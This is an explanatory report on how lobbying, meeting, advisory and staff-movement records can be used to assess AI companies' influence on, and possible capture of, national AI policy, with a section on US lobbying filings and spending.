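# Measuring AI companies' influence on national AI strategy from lobbying and personnel records

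## What the records are and what influence and capture mean

In 2026, the main drafters of the US and UK governments' AI action plans both joined frontier developers, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) and Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general AI models.

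An action plan of this kind is part of a national AI strategy, which comprises the plans, laws and major decisions that set a government's or the European Union's approach to AI. Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have a large stake in these strategies because governments decide about safety testing, copyright, chip exports and permits for data centres. The companies lobby, meet ministers, sit on advisory boards and hire people out of government, and governments recruit from the companies. Much of this activity leaves public records, which researchers and journalists use to work out how far the companies shape policy, although the records document contact rather than its effect on policy.

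### Access, influence, preference attainment and capture

Access is contact with decision-makers. If an AI company's chief executive meets a minister four times in a year and the head of a trade union never does, the chief executive has more access. This doesn't show that the chief executive influenced any decision, because the minister may have listened and then done the opposite of what the executive wanted.

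A company's influence is the difference between what a government decided and what it would have decided without the company's efforts. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, likewise treats influence as "a causal relation" between what an actor wants and what happens. Preference attainment is only how close the decision came to what the company asked for, whatever the cause.

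An invented example shows how preference attainment differs from influence. Possible AI laws are scored from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a strict licence for every large model). A company asks for 2 and parliament passes a law at 3. Preference attainment is high, since the law is one point away from the request. But the company had no influence if parliament would have passed the same law anyway, whereas it moved the law by five points if parliament would otherwise have chosen 8. A second company asks for 0 and gets 6. If parliament would otherwise have chosen 9, that company had three points of influence, even though the law is far from its request. Dür makes the same point: a group that fails to get its way may still have headed off something worse. Documents can often supply the request and the result, but nobody observes the law that would have passed otherwise, so every claim about influence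 depends on an estimate of it.

In a submission to the White House science office, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it "was pleased" with the US AI Action Plan for recognising how far the country's lead depends on chips, data, talent and energy. This is a case of preference attainment, because OpenAI got something it wanted. We can't tell from OpenAI's satisfaction whether it influenced the plan, since an administration already determined to build data centres might have written the same plan without hearing from the company.

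Regulatory capture is a much heavier charge. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". To show it, on their account, a critic has to do three things:

- set out a view of the public interest that is definite enough for someone to prove it wrong;
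- show that policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted;
- show that the industry acted on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

A company that persuades a ministry to drop a badly drafted clause has influenced policy without capturing the ministry. The closest American example of capture that Carpenter and Moss can find is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the defunct agency that controlled which airlines could enter the market, and even there they doubt that anyone has proved every element of capture.

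This is a high bar, and they concede that it may lead them to miss real cases, but they argue that the opposite mistake is far more common. In one of their examples, from 1927, the US Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band. Later writers attributed this to the quiet influence of established broadcasters who wanted to keep competitors off the air. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that a closer look found "essentially zero" evidence for this explanation, and that every major group, including listeners and radio manufacturers as well as the broadcasters, had supported the decision.

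### Where the idea of capture comes from

People suspected that industries could capture their regulators before scholars had a theory of capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the new Interstate Commerce Commission, arguing that such a body would come to share "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter proves only that one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted capture.

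The theory comes from the economist George Stigler, whose *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) treated regulation as a product that industries buy from politicians, and held that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". Governments have a power to compel that no company has. Industries want it used in their favour, and in return they offer politicians campaign money, fundraising and jobs. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* explains that, in Stigler's argument, an industry would generally rather have a rule that keeps newcomers out than a subsidy, which it would have to share with them. The public loses out because each voter has little at stake in any one rule and little reason to study it, while the companies have a great deal at stake. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", and he was less absolute than his reputation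 suggests, since the passage that Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day* (2018) reprints also allows that regulation "may be thrust upon" an industry.

Stigler's evidence was thin, and its weakness is relevant to reading lobbying records. He found that US states where railroads carried freight over short distances set tighter limits on truck weight. Trucks competed with trains mainly on short routes, so he inferred that the railroads were behind the limits. But states with long rail hauls also tend to be sparsely populated, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people where fewer use the roads. A government that cared only about safety could have produced the same pattern. Stigler elsewhere defended this style of inference, writing that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". The economist Roger Noll objects, and Carpenter and Moss agree, that every rule shifts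 income from some people to others, so a search for winners always finds some.

By the time Dal Bó (2006) reviewed the field in *Regulatory Capture*, economists had added models of lobbying by supplying information and of the revolving door (the movement of people between public office and the companies that the office affects). Dal Bó defined capture narrowly as regulated monopolies manipulating the agencies that are supposed to control them, and broadly as any process by which special interests "affect state intervention in any of its forms". The broad sense is nearly a synonym for influence, which is a good reason to prefer Carpenter and Moss's definition when asking whether AI companies have harmed the public. Dal Bó also judged the empirical evidence on capture "scarce".

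Carpenter and Moss add that capture comes in degrees. It is weak if industry pressure makes a regulation worse than it should be but the public is still better off with it than with no regulation. It is strong if the public would be better off scrapping the regulation, or replacing both it and the agency. Their concluding chapter defines B as the benefits of a regulation, K as its costs, C as the loss that capture causes, and η as the smallest net benefit at which the regulation is worth having. Without capture, the regulation is worth having if B − K is at least η. Capture is strong if B − K − C is below η. For example, if benefits are 100, costs are 60 and η is zero, capture that causes a loss of 30 is weak and capture that causes a loss of 50 is strong. They suspect that most regulation suffers from weak capture and that strong capture is rare.

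The calculation needs a regulation to evaluate, so it fits AI awkwardly. If companies persuade a government to pass no AI law, there is no B to subtract from. The comparison then has to be with the law that would otherwise have passed, which again cannot be observed.

### Capture in two directions

In Stigler's account, industries seek regulation to keep out competitors. Industries also try to weaken, delay or prevent rules, which Moss and Carpenter call "corrosive" capture and think is now probably considerably more common than the kind Stigler described. Most of the worry about AI companies in the US is also about corrosive capture. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stresses some goals at the expense of others. The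 interviews covered what the experts feared could happen and didn't test whether it had.

The older fear also has defenders. In *Law Proofing the Future*, a law professor's case against writing new laws specially for AI, Dickinson (2026) argues that large technology companies promote standards that mirror their own internal practices, knowing that smaller competitors will struggle to meet them. The main example is California's 2018 consumer privacy act. A property developer had funded a ballot initiative for strong privacy rights, and legislators hurried through their own law to head it off. Industry groups tried to change the text rather than defeat it. On Dickinson's account, they softened its toughest provisions, and the compliance costs that remained were easier for large companies to bear than for small ones. Dickinson also grants that the law meaningfully expanded users' rights. By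 Carpenter and Moss's test, that would make this weak capture at most. It is also hard to reconcile with the article's conclusion that the alternative to the status quo is "whatever Google might wish the law to be".

A rule that burdens small companies more than large ones doesn't by itself show capture, because the rule can still do good on balance. According to *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022), the economist Sam Peltzman notes that the US requirement to prove new drugs safe and effective costs small innovators proportionately more than established firms, and that the bank safety rules of 2010 led many smaller banks to close.

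A frontier developer's request for regulation does not by itself show whether the company is seeking capture. The company may think the technology is dangerous, expect the rule to hurt its rivals more than itself, or want a mild law in place before a harsh one arrives, as in California. It may have more than one of these motives at once. Opposition to a rule is just as ambiguous, since some rules are bad. The specific clauses the company asked for, who would bear the cost, and the likely alternative are better evidence.

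### Why governments need the contact

Governments have legitimate reasons to meet AI companies, which know much more about frontier models than governments do. Dickinson separates two gaps in governments' knowledge. The first is a lack of expertise, which hiring could in principle fix. In April 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise". The second is a lack of knowledge about practice, such as how companies adjust models once the public is using them and how they trade one risk against another. The companies hold that knowledge, so a ministry that refused to meet them would write worse rules. Wei and colleagues, who study capture, also call industry participation an important part of making policy.

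The political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose model Moss and Carpenter summarise, shows that in a complicated field decisions can lean towards industry even when the regulator is pursuing the public interest, because the regulator depends on business for information. Such regulation may still be better than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. The legal scholar James Kwak describes another possibility, cultural capture, in which officials absorb the industry's view of the world until they sincerely believe that its agenda serves the public. From outside, an official who has absorbed a company's outlook looks much like one who has learned something true from it, and their diaries will have the same entries.

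### The four kinds of record

Four kinds of public record cover companies' dealings with government. A lobbying register lists who lobbies, their clients, the subjects they lobby on and sometimes their spending. A meeting log lists meetings between outside organisations and ministers, officials or legislators. Membership lists show who holds advisory seats, meaning places on official bodies that advise a government or draft rules or standards for it. Staff-movement records track people who move between jobs in government and industry, known as the revolving door.

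| Record | UK | EU | US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lobbying register: who files | Consultant lobbyists only | Organisations seeking senior-level meetings | Lobbying firms; companies with in-house lobbyists |
| What it shows | Client names | Estimated spending, staff, files of interest | Spending, issues, bodies contacted |
| How often | Quarterly | Yearly | Quarterly |
| Largest gap | Companies' own lobbyists | Lobbying of national governments | Officials met, positions taken |
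| Meeting log: who files | Departments, for ministers and top officials | Commissioners, Commission managers, members of parliament | A few agencies; no general duty |
| What it shows | Organisation, date, brief purpose | Organisation, date, subject | Attendees, rule under discussion |
| How often | Quarterly | Within weeks, for the Commission | Meeting by meeting |
| Largest gap | Most special advisers' meetings | Most contacts with national diplomats | Most White House and congressional meetings |
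| Advisory seats: who files | Each department, by its own practice | Commission departments with expert groups | Agencies with formal advisory committees |
| What it shows | Names, sometimes interests | Members, agendas, minutes | Members, charters, meeting records |
| How often | On appointment | As membership changes | Ongoing, with yearly review |
| Largest gap | Informal advisers | Private standards bodies | Advisers outside formal committees |
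| Staff movements: who files | Departing ministers and senior officials | Departing commissioners and senior officials | Senior officials; registered lobbyists |
| What it shows | New employer, conditions | New job, conditions | Officials' finances; lobbyists' past posts |
| How often | Case by case | Case by case, with yearly lists | On entry, yearly, on exit |
| Largest gap | Junior staff | Mid-level staff | Later jobs outside lobbying |

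The records have different gaps in different countries, which makes comparison difficult. An AI company's own employees can lobby a British minister without appearing in the UK register, so researchers there have to rely mainly on the meeting log. US records have good figures on spending but very little on who met whom. A company with no entries may not have lobbied, or it may have had no duty to file.

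Records of staff movements are similarly uneven. In the UK, an official committee, ACOBA, published its advice on former prime minister Rishi Sunak's paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic in *Business Appointment Application* (2025). For the drafter of the US plan, the nearest equivalent is a career history from a private watchdog, the Revolving Door Project's *Dean Ball*.

Some kinds of influence leave no entry in any of the four types of record. Dür lists direct lobbying, public campaigns, helping to choose decision-makers, and structural power, where a government gives way because a business might invest elsewhere. Registers and meeting logs capture direct lobbying, and staff records and membership lists capture part of how businesses help choose decision-makers. When Wei and colleagues asked 17 experts how AI companies exert influence, 15 named agenda-setting, 13 named advocacy and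 10 named the capture of academic research. Of these three, only advocacy reliably produces a filing. Structural power can work without a company asking for anything, so a minister who drops a rule for fear of losing a data centre to another country produces no filing.

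## How influence can be inferred from the records

Nobody can observe the decision a government would have made without a company's efforts, so researchers infer influence from other evidence. Their methods, roughly from weakest to strongest, are counting contacts and money, asking insiders, scoring preference attainment (how closely a decision matches what the company wanted), comparing drafts with submissions, tracing the process behind a decision, and finding a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes someone's access while most other things stay the same.

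### Counting contacts and money

Using only a lobbying register or a meeting log, a researcher can add up one company's meetings or spending and compare the total with those of unions, charities or smaller companies. If the records are complete, the comparison shows how unequal access was.

The amount of lobbying a group does is a poor measure of its influence. In Dür's example of EU farm subsidies, the European Commission is likely to anticipate the farm lobbies' reaction before it proposes any reform, so the lobbies can have a lot of influence while doing very little lobbying. Other groups lobby hard for reasons unrelated to policy, such as attracting new members or satisfying existing ones. A company may also spend the most on lobbying when policy is going against it.

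Companies that shape a proposal before the Commission publishes it have no need to lobby once it reaches parliament, so a researcher who counts only the later meetings will wrongly conclude that these companies were ineffective. Researchers also can't tell who asked for a meeting from a log entry that gives only a name, a date and a subject.

### Asking insiders

Researchers can ask groups how influential they were, ask them about each other, or ask outside experts. This is fairly cheap and can capture influence through channels that leave no filing, since someone judging a company's overall influence will probably consider its public campaigns and economic weight as well as its meetings.

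Asking people who has influence measures reputation. Lobbyists have reasons to exaggerate their influence to the members who pay them, and reasons to play it down in case opponents organise against them. On EU trade policy, Dür reports, non-governmental organisations complain that business has the influence and they don't, while business lobbyists complain about the power of non-governmental organisations. Experts may let one prominent case affect how they judge many others, or simply repeat earlier studies or the common belief that big companies are powerful. A general rating also doesn't show which decision changed, or how.

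### Scoring preference attainment

To score preference attainment, a researcher needs a record of what the company wanted, the final decision, and a scale on which to place both. If a draft was published, the researcher can also measure how far the final decision moved from it.

Take an invented example. On a strictness scale of 0 to 10, a government's draft AI rule stands at 8. A company wants 3, and the final rule is 5. Call the draft D, the company's request A and the final rule F. The share of the distance that the rule moved towards the company is:

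(D − F) / (D − A) = (8 − 5) / (8 − 3) = 3/5 = 60%

That looks like a large success for the company. But suppose that other pressures, such as objections from universities and a change of minister, would have brought the rule down to 6 on their own. Call this unobserved outcome N. The company's influence is N − F, or 1 point, and as a share of the same distance it is:

(N − F) / (D − A) = (6 − 5) / (8 − 3) = 1/5 = 20%

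Everything in the formula for movement is on paper. The formula for influence contains N, which is an estimate, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Rule without the company's efforts (N) | Company's influence | Share of the distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 4 points | 80% |
| 8 | 3 points | 60% |
| 6 | 1 point | 20% |
| 5 | None | 0% |
| 4 | −1 point | −20% |

If N is 9, other groups were about to make the rule stricter than the draft, and the company both stopped them and made the rule weaker than the draft. If N is 4, the company's lobbying backfired. The documents are the same in all five rows. Dür thinks studies that score preference attainment have particular difficulty controlling for other forces, including rival lobbies and public opinion.

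The figures for A and D can mislead as well. A company that wants 3 may ask for 1 as a bargaining position, which would cut the measured movement from 60% to 43%. A company may also ask for less than it wants, which would inflate the measure. Wei and colleagues report that many industry players who back AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If the company had already talked officials down from 9 to 8 before they published the draft, the calculation would miss that change. AI laws also have dozens of clauses, so someone has to decide how much weight to give each one before placing the whole law on a single scale.

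### Comparing drafts with submissions

Comparing texts avoids some of this, because a researcher can work clause by clause. US rulemaking suits the method unusually well because the proposed rule, the written comments on it and the final rule are all normally public. Anyone may comment, and the agency must consider the comments before it publishes the final rule.

In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They concluded that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and that other commenters did not. Businesses also had more influence when they made up a larger share of the commenters. Earlier studies had found little sign of a bias towards business.

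Two decades later, Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) covered 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and distinguished between agencies acknowledging a comment and changing the rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a study of the evidence that commenters cite on AI, reports that about two thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. In Love's view, agencies do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

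Love's result is a good reason to ignore how often an official document cites a company. The companies behind the other third of citations weren't necessarily influential, because the agency may have had its own reasons for the change. An unchanged clause doesn't prove that a company failed to influence the document either, since companies also comment to keep drafts they like.

Some researchers look for the commenter's wording in the final rule. For *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI tools that give feedback on proposed rules, researchers had a language model classify 1,000 matched sets of a comment, a proposed provision and a final provision, then checked the labels by hand. In 13.8% of the matches, the final rule contained specific phrasing from the comment that was absent from the proposal. In another 15.8%, the agency addressed the commenter's concern in its own words. The agency rejected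 the suggestion in 35.4%, and the remaining 35.0% shared a topic but showed no evidence of influence. Copying was more common in provisions the agency had added (26.0%) than in those it had modified (10.8%).

Copied wording is probably the best textual evidence of influence, but it can appear even when the company had no effect on the policy. An official who has already decided to add an exemption still needs a sentence for it, and may take a well-drafted one from a company's submission. The requests that succeed most often may also be the least important. Shapiro found in *When Will They Listen?* that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised about rules with a large economic impact. Comments that only asked for clearer language led to changes more than half the time, while substantive requests succeeded significantly less often.

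A larger problem is that agencies rewrite their proposals heavily anyway. Leahey argues in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* that scholars should track individual instructions to regulated parties rather than whole documents. If two thirds of proposed instructions don't survive, a company that objects to one will probably see it change even if nobody reads the objection.

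Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, tested this on rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Of the 36 rulemakings they selected, 29 yielded usable proposed obligations, 12,243 in total. The agency revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. The difference shrank and became statistically inconclusive when Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, so it may only reflect that some rulemakings attract many comments and also change a lot. Obligations that drew opposition changed about as often as those that drew support (62.3% and 68.3%). Most of the revisions were to obligations that no commenter in the sample had addressed.

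I would not lean too hard on that last result.

Of the comments the agency received, 56.8% consist only of an attachment, the format many organisations use. Fan and Yao recovered text from a limited sample of these, so some commenters may have addressed the supposedly ignored obligations in attachments outside the sample.

Lobbying also continues after the comment period. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews important rules before agencies issue them, and outside groups can lobby during the review. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 regulations that OIRA reviewed. Rules that drew more lobbying tended to change more, and rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied. They found no similar effect for public interest groups, but, as they write in The Regulatory Review's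 *OIRA’s Impact on Rulemaking* (2020), those groups lobbied unopposed in only a handful of cases. They argue that the late timing strengthens the causal claim, since the president and OIRA have already had many chances to shape the draft. The timing helps, but a controversial rule may attract both more lobbyists and a more thorough rewrite.

Groups may also mobilise where they expect to win, in which case their success rate would be high even if they had no effect. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* raises this possibility. The chapter studies public pressure campaigns and scores by hand whether coalitions got what they sought.

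Text comparison is harder outside rulemaking. In *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023), Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues used language models to match lobby groups' position papers with members' speeches and amendments from 2014 to 2019. They checked the links against retweets and disclosed meetings, and their best method scored 0.77 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They say that a match means similar views and doesn't establish that the lobby influenced the member. They left out individual companies, which rarely publish their own position papers and mostly work through associations. Where a government publishes only a finished AI strategy, with no draft, outsiders can compare it with submissions but can't see what changed during drafting.

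### Process tracing

Process tracing means reconstructing the steps between a company's lobbying and the decision. The researcher establishes what the company wanted, whom it reached, how those people responded, how far the decision matched the request and whether the company was satisfied. This takes documents, press reports and usually interviews. A researcher with only a few cases can study each closely enough to take rival explanations seriously.

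Dür's main example is Maria Green Cowles' 1995 study of the European Round Table of Industrialists and the Single European Act, the treaty that relaunched European integration in the 1980s. Cowles credited the group with a causal role because it had access to key decision-makers, its ideas reappeared in the decisions, and its activity coincided with the relaunch. This is better evidence than a count of meetings, but there might have been much the same evidence if governments had already wanted a single market. Evidence that an official held one view before a meeting and another afterwards would be stronger, especially if nothing else had happened in between.

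Such evidence is rare. If lobbying happened in private, a strict researcher may find a link missing and wrongly conclude there was no influence. Interviews can fill such gaps, but lobbyists like to take credit, officials like to appear independent, and both forget things. In Brussels the easiest people to interview are often Commission officials, who may have a stake in one version of events.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as influential. An oil shipping forum opposed a European compensation fund for oil pollution, and the EU didn't create one. The researcher who studied the case still judged the forum not particularly influential, because it had influenced only technical questions. Dür objects that a group which achieves its aims should count as highly influential. Researchers also tend to trace the most conflictual decisions, which creates a selection bias. Studying AI policy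 through its best-known fights creates the same bias.

### Natural experiments

The best-known natural experiment on lobbying is in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012), which examines what happens to lobbyists who used to work for a US senator when that senator leaves office. These lobbyists lose a connection to a sitting senator but keep their knowledge of policy and procedure, so a sudden fall in their revenue is a fairly clean measure of what the connection was worth.

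Lobbyists' revenue fell by 24% on average after a senator they were connected to left office, according to a working paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010). The drop was immediate, lasting and out of line with earlier trends, and it also appeared in a small subsample of unexpected departures. The unexpected departures matter because a planned retirement gives lobbyists and clients time to rearrange their business, and a senator who is losing support may be worth less to clients before leaving.

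This is strong evidence that clients pay for access, but it doesn't show what the access achieved, because the calculation includes no laws or votes. Clients may overestimate what a connection can do, or may pay mainly for early news of the Senate's plans. On average, 76% of the revenue remained after the senator left, so other contacts and expertise were presumably worth a lot too.

The method depends on good records, and people who lobby without registering don't appear in them. Draca, introducing later work on unregistered lobbyists, called disclosure rules such as the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 crucial to the study. The method would also be hard to apply to a former official who joins an AI company's own staff, because that person has no separate client revenue to track.

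To measure influence on AI policy in this way, a researcher would need an event such as the resignation, because of illness, of a minister who is close to one company and halfway through drafting a law, and preferably many such events. Researchers can sometimes use changes in the law instead, as in studies of cooling-off periods, during which former officials are barred from lobbying. National AI strategies are few and each is different, so process tracing will usually be the best method.

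### Why agreement with industry doesn't prove capture

Even convincing evidence of influence does not establish capture. Carpenter (2013) argues in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that generations of researchers have shown a correlation between what agencies decided and what the industry wanted, but that few have ruled out other explanations. Officials may be representing people who happen to agree with the industry, they may have rational grounds for giving weight to particular features of firms, or the public interest may coincide with the industry's on that issue.

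This step is easy to skip, as an example from cotton mills shows. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large firms stopped pushing to change the federal limits on cotton dust once they had complied with them. He presumed this was because the cost of compliance now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule's stability could equally come from inertia, from the many obstacles to changing any American policy, or from broad public support. They compare Viscusi's reasoning to convicting a son of murder because neighbours heard him argue with his father a few days earlier, when the argument only justifies investigating him as a suspect.

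Cases where the companies and the public clearly wanted different things are the most useful for meeting this standard of proof, because capture and good representation look the same when the two agree. It also helps to know what officials believed before the lobbying, what reasons they gave for changing course, and whether they made similar concessions to groups with less access.

The hardest part of that standard to meet is defining the public interest. In a post on ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the purposes written into statutes, so that capture means policy that serves industry at the expense of what the legislature intended. This works fairly well for an agency with a founding law, but much less well for an AI action plan, which may not carry out any particular statute, or for a decision not to legislate. Carpenter also concedes that there are no agreed measurements or warning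 signs for capture, and that universities, which might seem the natural judges, depend partly on corporate money.

### Two broad studies of AI policy

Two studies have tried to map AI companies' influence as a whole. In one, Wei and colleagues interviewed experts in January and February 2024, holding 17 sessions of 40 to 60 minutes, including one with a group. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The researchers found them through published lists, web searches and referrals, and did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

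The most common answers were agenda-setting, advocacy and the capture of academic research, followed by companies' control over information (9 of 17 interviews), the status that policymakers attach to technical experts and executives (7) and influence over the media (7). Donations and gifts came up as an important channel in only four interviews, and deliberate obstruction of procedures in only one. Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time. They also named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but there was much less agreement on the rest, which makes it hard to say what policy would look like without capture.

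These numbers count the interviews in which each tactic came up. If 15 experts mention agenda-setting, the tactic is widely noticed, but it may or may not have changed any policy. The table of mechanisms may also have prompted some answers. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was not random, that they looked only at harmful influence, and that the patterns may change once governments start to enforce AI rules. They warn readers against concluding that US AI policy has been captured.

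In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 articles for 27 patterns of corporate capture, which they had drawn from earlier literature and media reports. The articles were published between 2023 and 2025 around four events: the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the international AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. The most common involved what they call narrative capture, such as the claims that "regulation stifles innovation" or that rules are "red tape". "Elusion of law", meaning violations or contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law, was also common.

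The list is a useful guide to tactics, but the count of 249 doesn't measure how much influence the companies had. The count depends on what journalists chose to cover during four unusually busy periods. A failed lobbying campaign can fit a pattern as well as a successful one, and some of the patterns, such as breaking copyright law, aren't about shaping policy. A minister who says that regulation stifles innovation may have learned the phrase from a company or may already have believed it. Birhane and colleagues conclude that the industry has an outsized influence on regulation. That may be true, but establishing it would require comparing particular decisions with what governments would otherwise have done.

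### The five checks

Dür recommends combining methods because they fail in different ways. Five checks make a workable combination for AI policy, where the records are patchy and natural experiments are scarce.

1. Was access unequal? Meeting logs, registers, advisory seats and staff movements can answer this, provided that the comparison includes other groups with a stake in the decision. A company with 20 meetings is unremarkable if its critics also had 20.
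2. Did the company record its position beforehand? A submission, letter or leaked document has to predate the decision. Praise afterwards is weak evidence, because companies often welcome decisions they had no part in.
3. Did the decision move towards that position? This needs an earlier draft or a stated government policy as a starting point. Movement on a specific and unusual request is better evidence than movement on something vague, such as support for innovation.
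4. What else could have caused the movement? The candidates include the government's existing beliefs, an election, other lobbies, pressure from abroad and plain errors in the draft. This check amounts to estimating N in the worked example, and a claim of influence is only as good as the answer.
5. What did the companies lose, and where did they disagree? A list of victories alone will make any active lobby look powerful. Disagreements matter for a further reason: if one frontier developer asks for a strict rule and another asks for none, at least one of them will be disappointed whatever the government does, and the other can look influential without having had any effect.

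## The US lobbying filings and the fight over state AI laws

American lobbying filings contain more financial detail than British or European ones, and since 2025 researchers have been able to compare them with an unusually clear dispute over whether the federal government should bar or override state AI laws. Several AI companies have asked it to do so. Congress has voted on the idea, the president has issued an order about it, and the companies have disagreed over it in public.

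### How to read a filing

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers paid contacts with members of Congress, their staff and senior officials in the executive branch. Someone counts as a lobbyist for a client if they make more than one such contact and lobbying makes up at least 20% of their work time for that client over any three-month period. A company that employs a lobbyist has to register if it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. A lobbying firm has to register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) sets out these thresholds. The dollar amounts took effect in January 2025 and change with inflation every four years.

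Registrants then report every quarter. A report gives:

- the total spent on lobbying (or, for a lobbying firm, the income from one client), rounded to the nearest $10,000;
- codes for broad subject areas such as trade, followed by the specific issues and any bill numbers;
- which houses of Congress and which federal agencies the lobbyists contacted;
- the lobbyists' names.

The total covers more than lobbyists' pay. A company has to include the cost of a researcher's time preparing talking points, its chief executive's trip to see an official, and the share of its trade association dues that funds lobbying. It can leave out advertisements that urge the public to write to Congress. But companies may choose to report under the tax code's definition of lobbying instead, which requires them to include spending on lobbying state officials and on urging the public to contact officials. Two companies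 doing the same things can therefore report different totals, and the difference will be largest when they are fighting state and federal laws at the same time.

The filings don't break down spending by issue. In *Feeling the Elephant*, cainhillier examines a report from the last quarter of 2024, when Microsoft paid the firm West Front Strategies $60,000. One entry covers AI along with cloud computing, supply chain security, privacy, government surveillance and the liability of online platforms. Other entries cover antitrust and patents. Outsiders can't tell how the $60,000 was divided among these subjects, which senators or aides the three lobbyists spoke to, or what they asked for. Under House guidance, a bill number alone is not an adequate description of an issue, but a company can describe the issue adequately without disclosing whether it supports or opposes the bill.

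The filings leave out contacts with most career civil servants, who are not on the act's list of officials. They also leave out technical discussions that a government contract requires, which is relevant to AI companies that sell to the government. White House visitor logs do not reliably fill the gap, because no law requires a president to publish them. The Obama and Biden administrations published them voluntarily, Trump stopped in 2017, and his second administration appears not to have resumed.

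The information that companies file is fairly reliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits a sample of reports every year, and in its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), lobbyists could document the income or expenses in an estimated 94% of reports. However, about 22% of reports may have failed to properly disclose lobbyists' earlier government jobs, which makes the filings less useful for studying the revolving door. Congress doesn't require GAO to look for companies that should have registered but didn't.

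### What the companies spent

OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, according to the tracking site PowerMap (2026). Its figures need some caution because it assigns Meta's 2025 total to 2024. Anthropic began lobbying in 2023 and spent $210,000 that year, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026).

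Most of the growth in lobbying spending came later. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $360,000 and OpenAI spent $560,000. A year later, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

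The older technology companies still spend far more. The table combines these reports with annual totals from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) and second-quarter figures from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Microsoft's figure for the first quarter of 2026 is calculated from its second-quarter figure, which was 13% higher.

| Federal lobbying, $ million | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
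| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2.1 (to September) | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Nvidia | – | – | 1.25 |
| Microsoft | 2.0 (Q3 only) | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Google | 13.1 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Meta | 26.3 | 7.1 | 6.0 |

Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, again the most of any large technology company. The best-known figure for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia that quarter is a combined $7.5 million, which is hard to compare with the table for reasons explained below.

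Meta's total overstates its AI lobbying, since the company also lobbies on children's safety, privacy, encryption and other issues. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably spend a much larger share of their lobbying money on AI. Even so, rising spending is weak evidence of growing influence. Anthropic's quarterly lobbying spending reached record levels during a dispute with the Pentagon over what the military may use its models for, and the subjects listed in its early 2026 filings include defence procurement and "acceptable use policy". In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company, and its models went offline while it negotiated.

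Reported lobbying spending seems to track effort. Thieme (2023) tested this in Wisconsin, where organisations have to report their lobbyists' hours and pay. Changes in spending matched changes in hours fairly well overall, though less well for hired firms than for in-house lobbyists. So the rise in the companies' totals probably reflects a real rise in activity.

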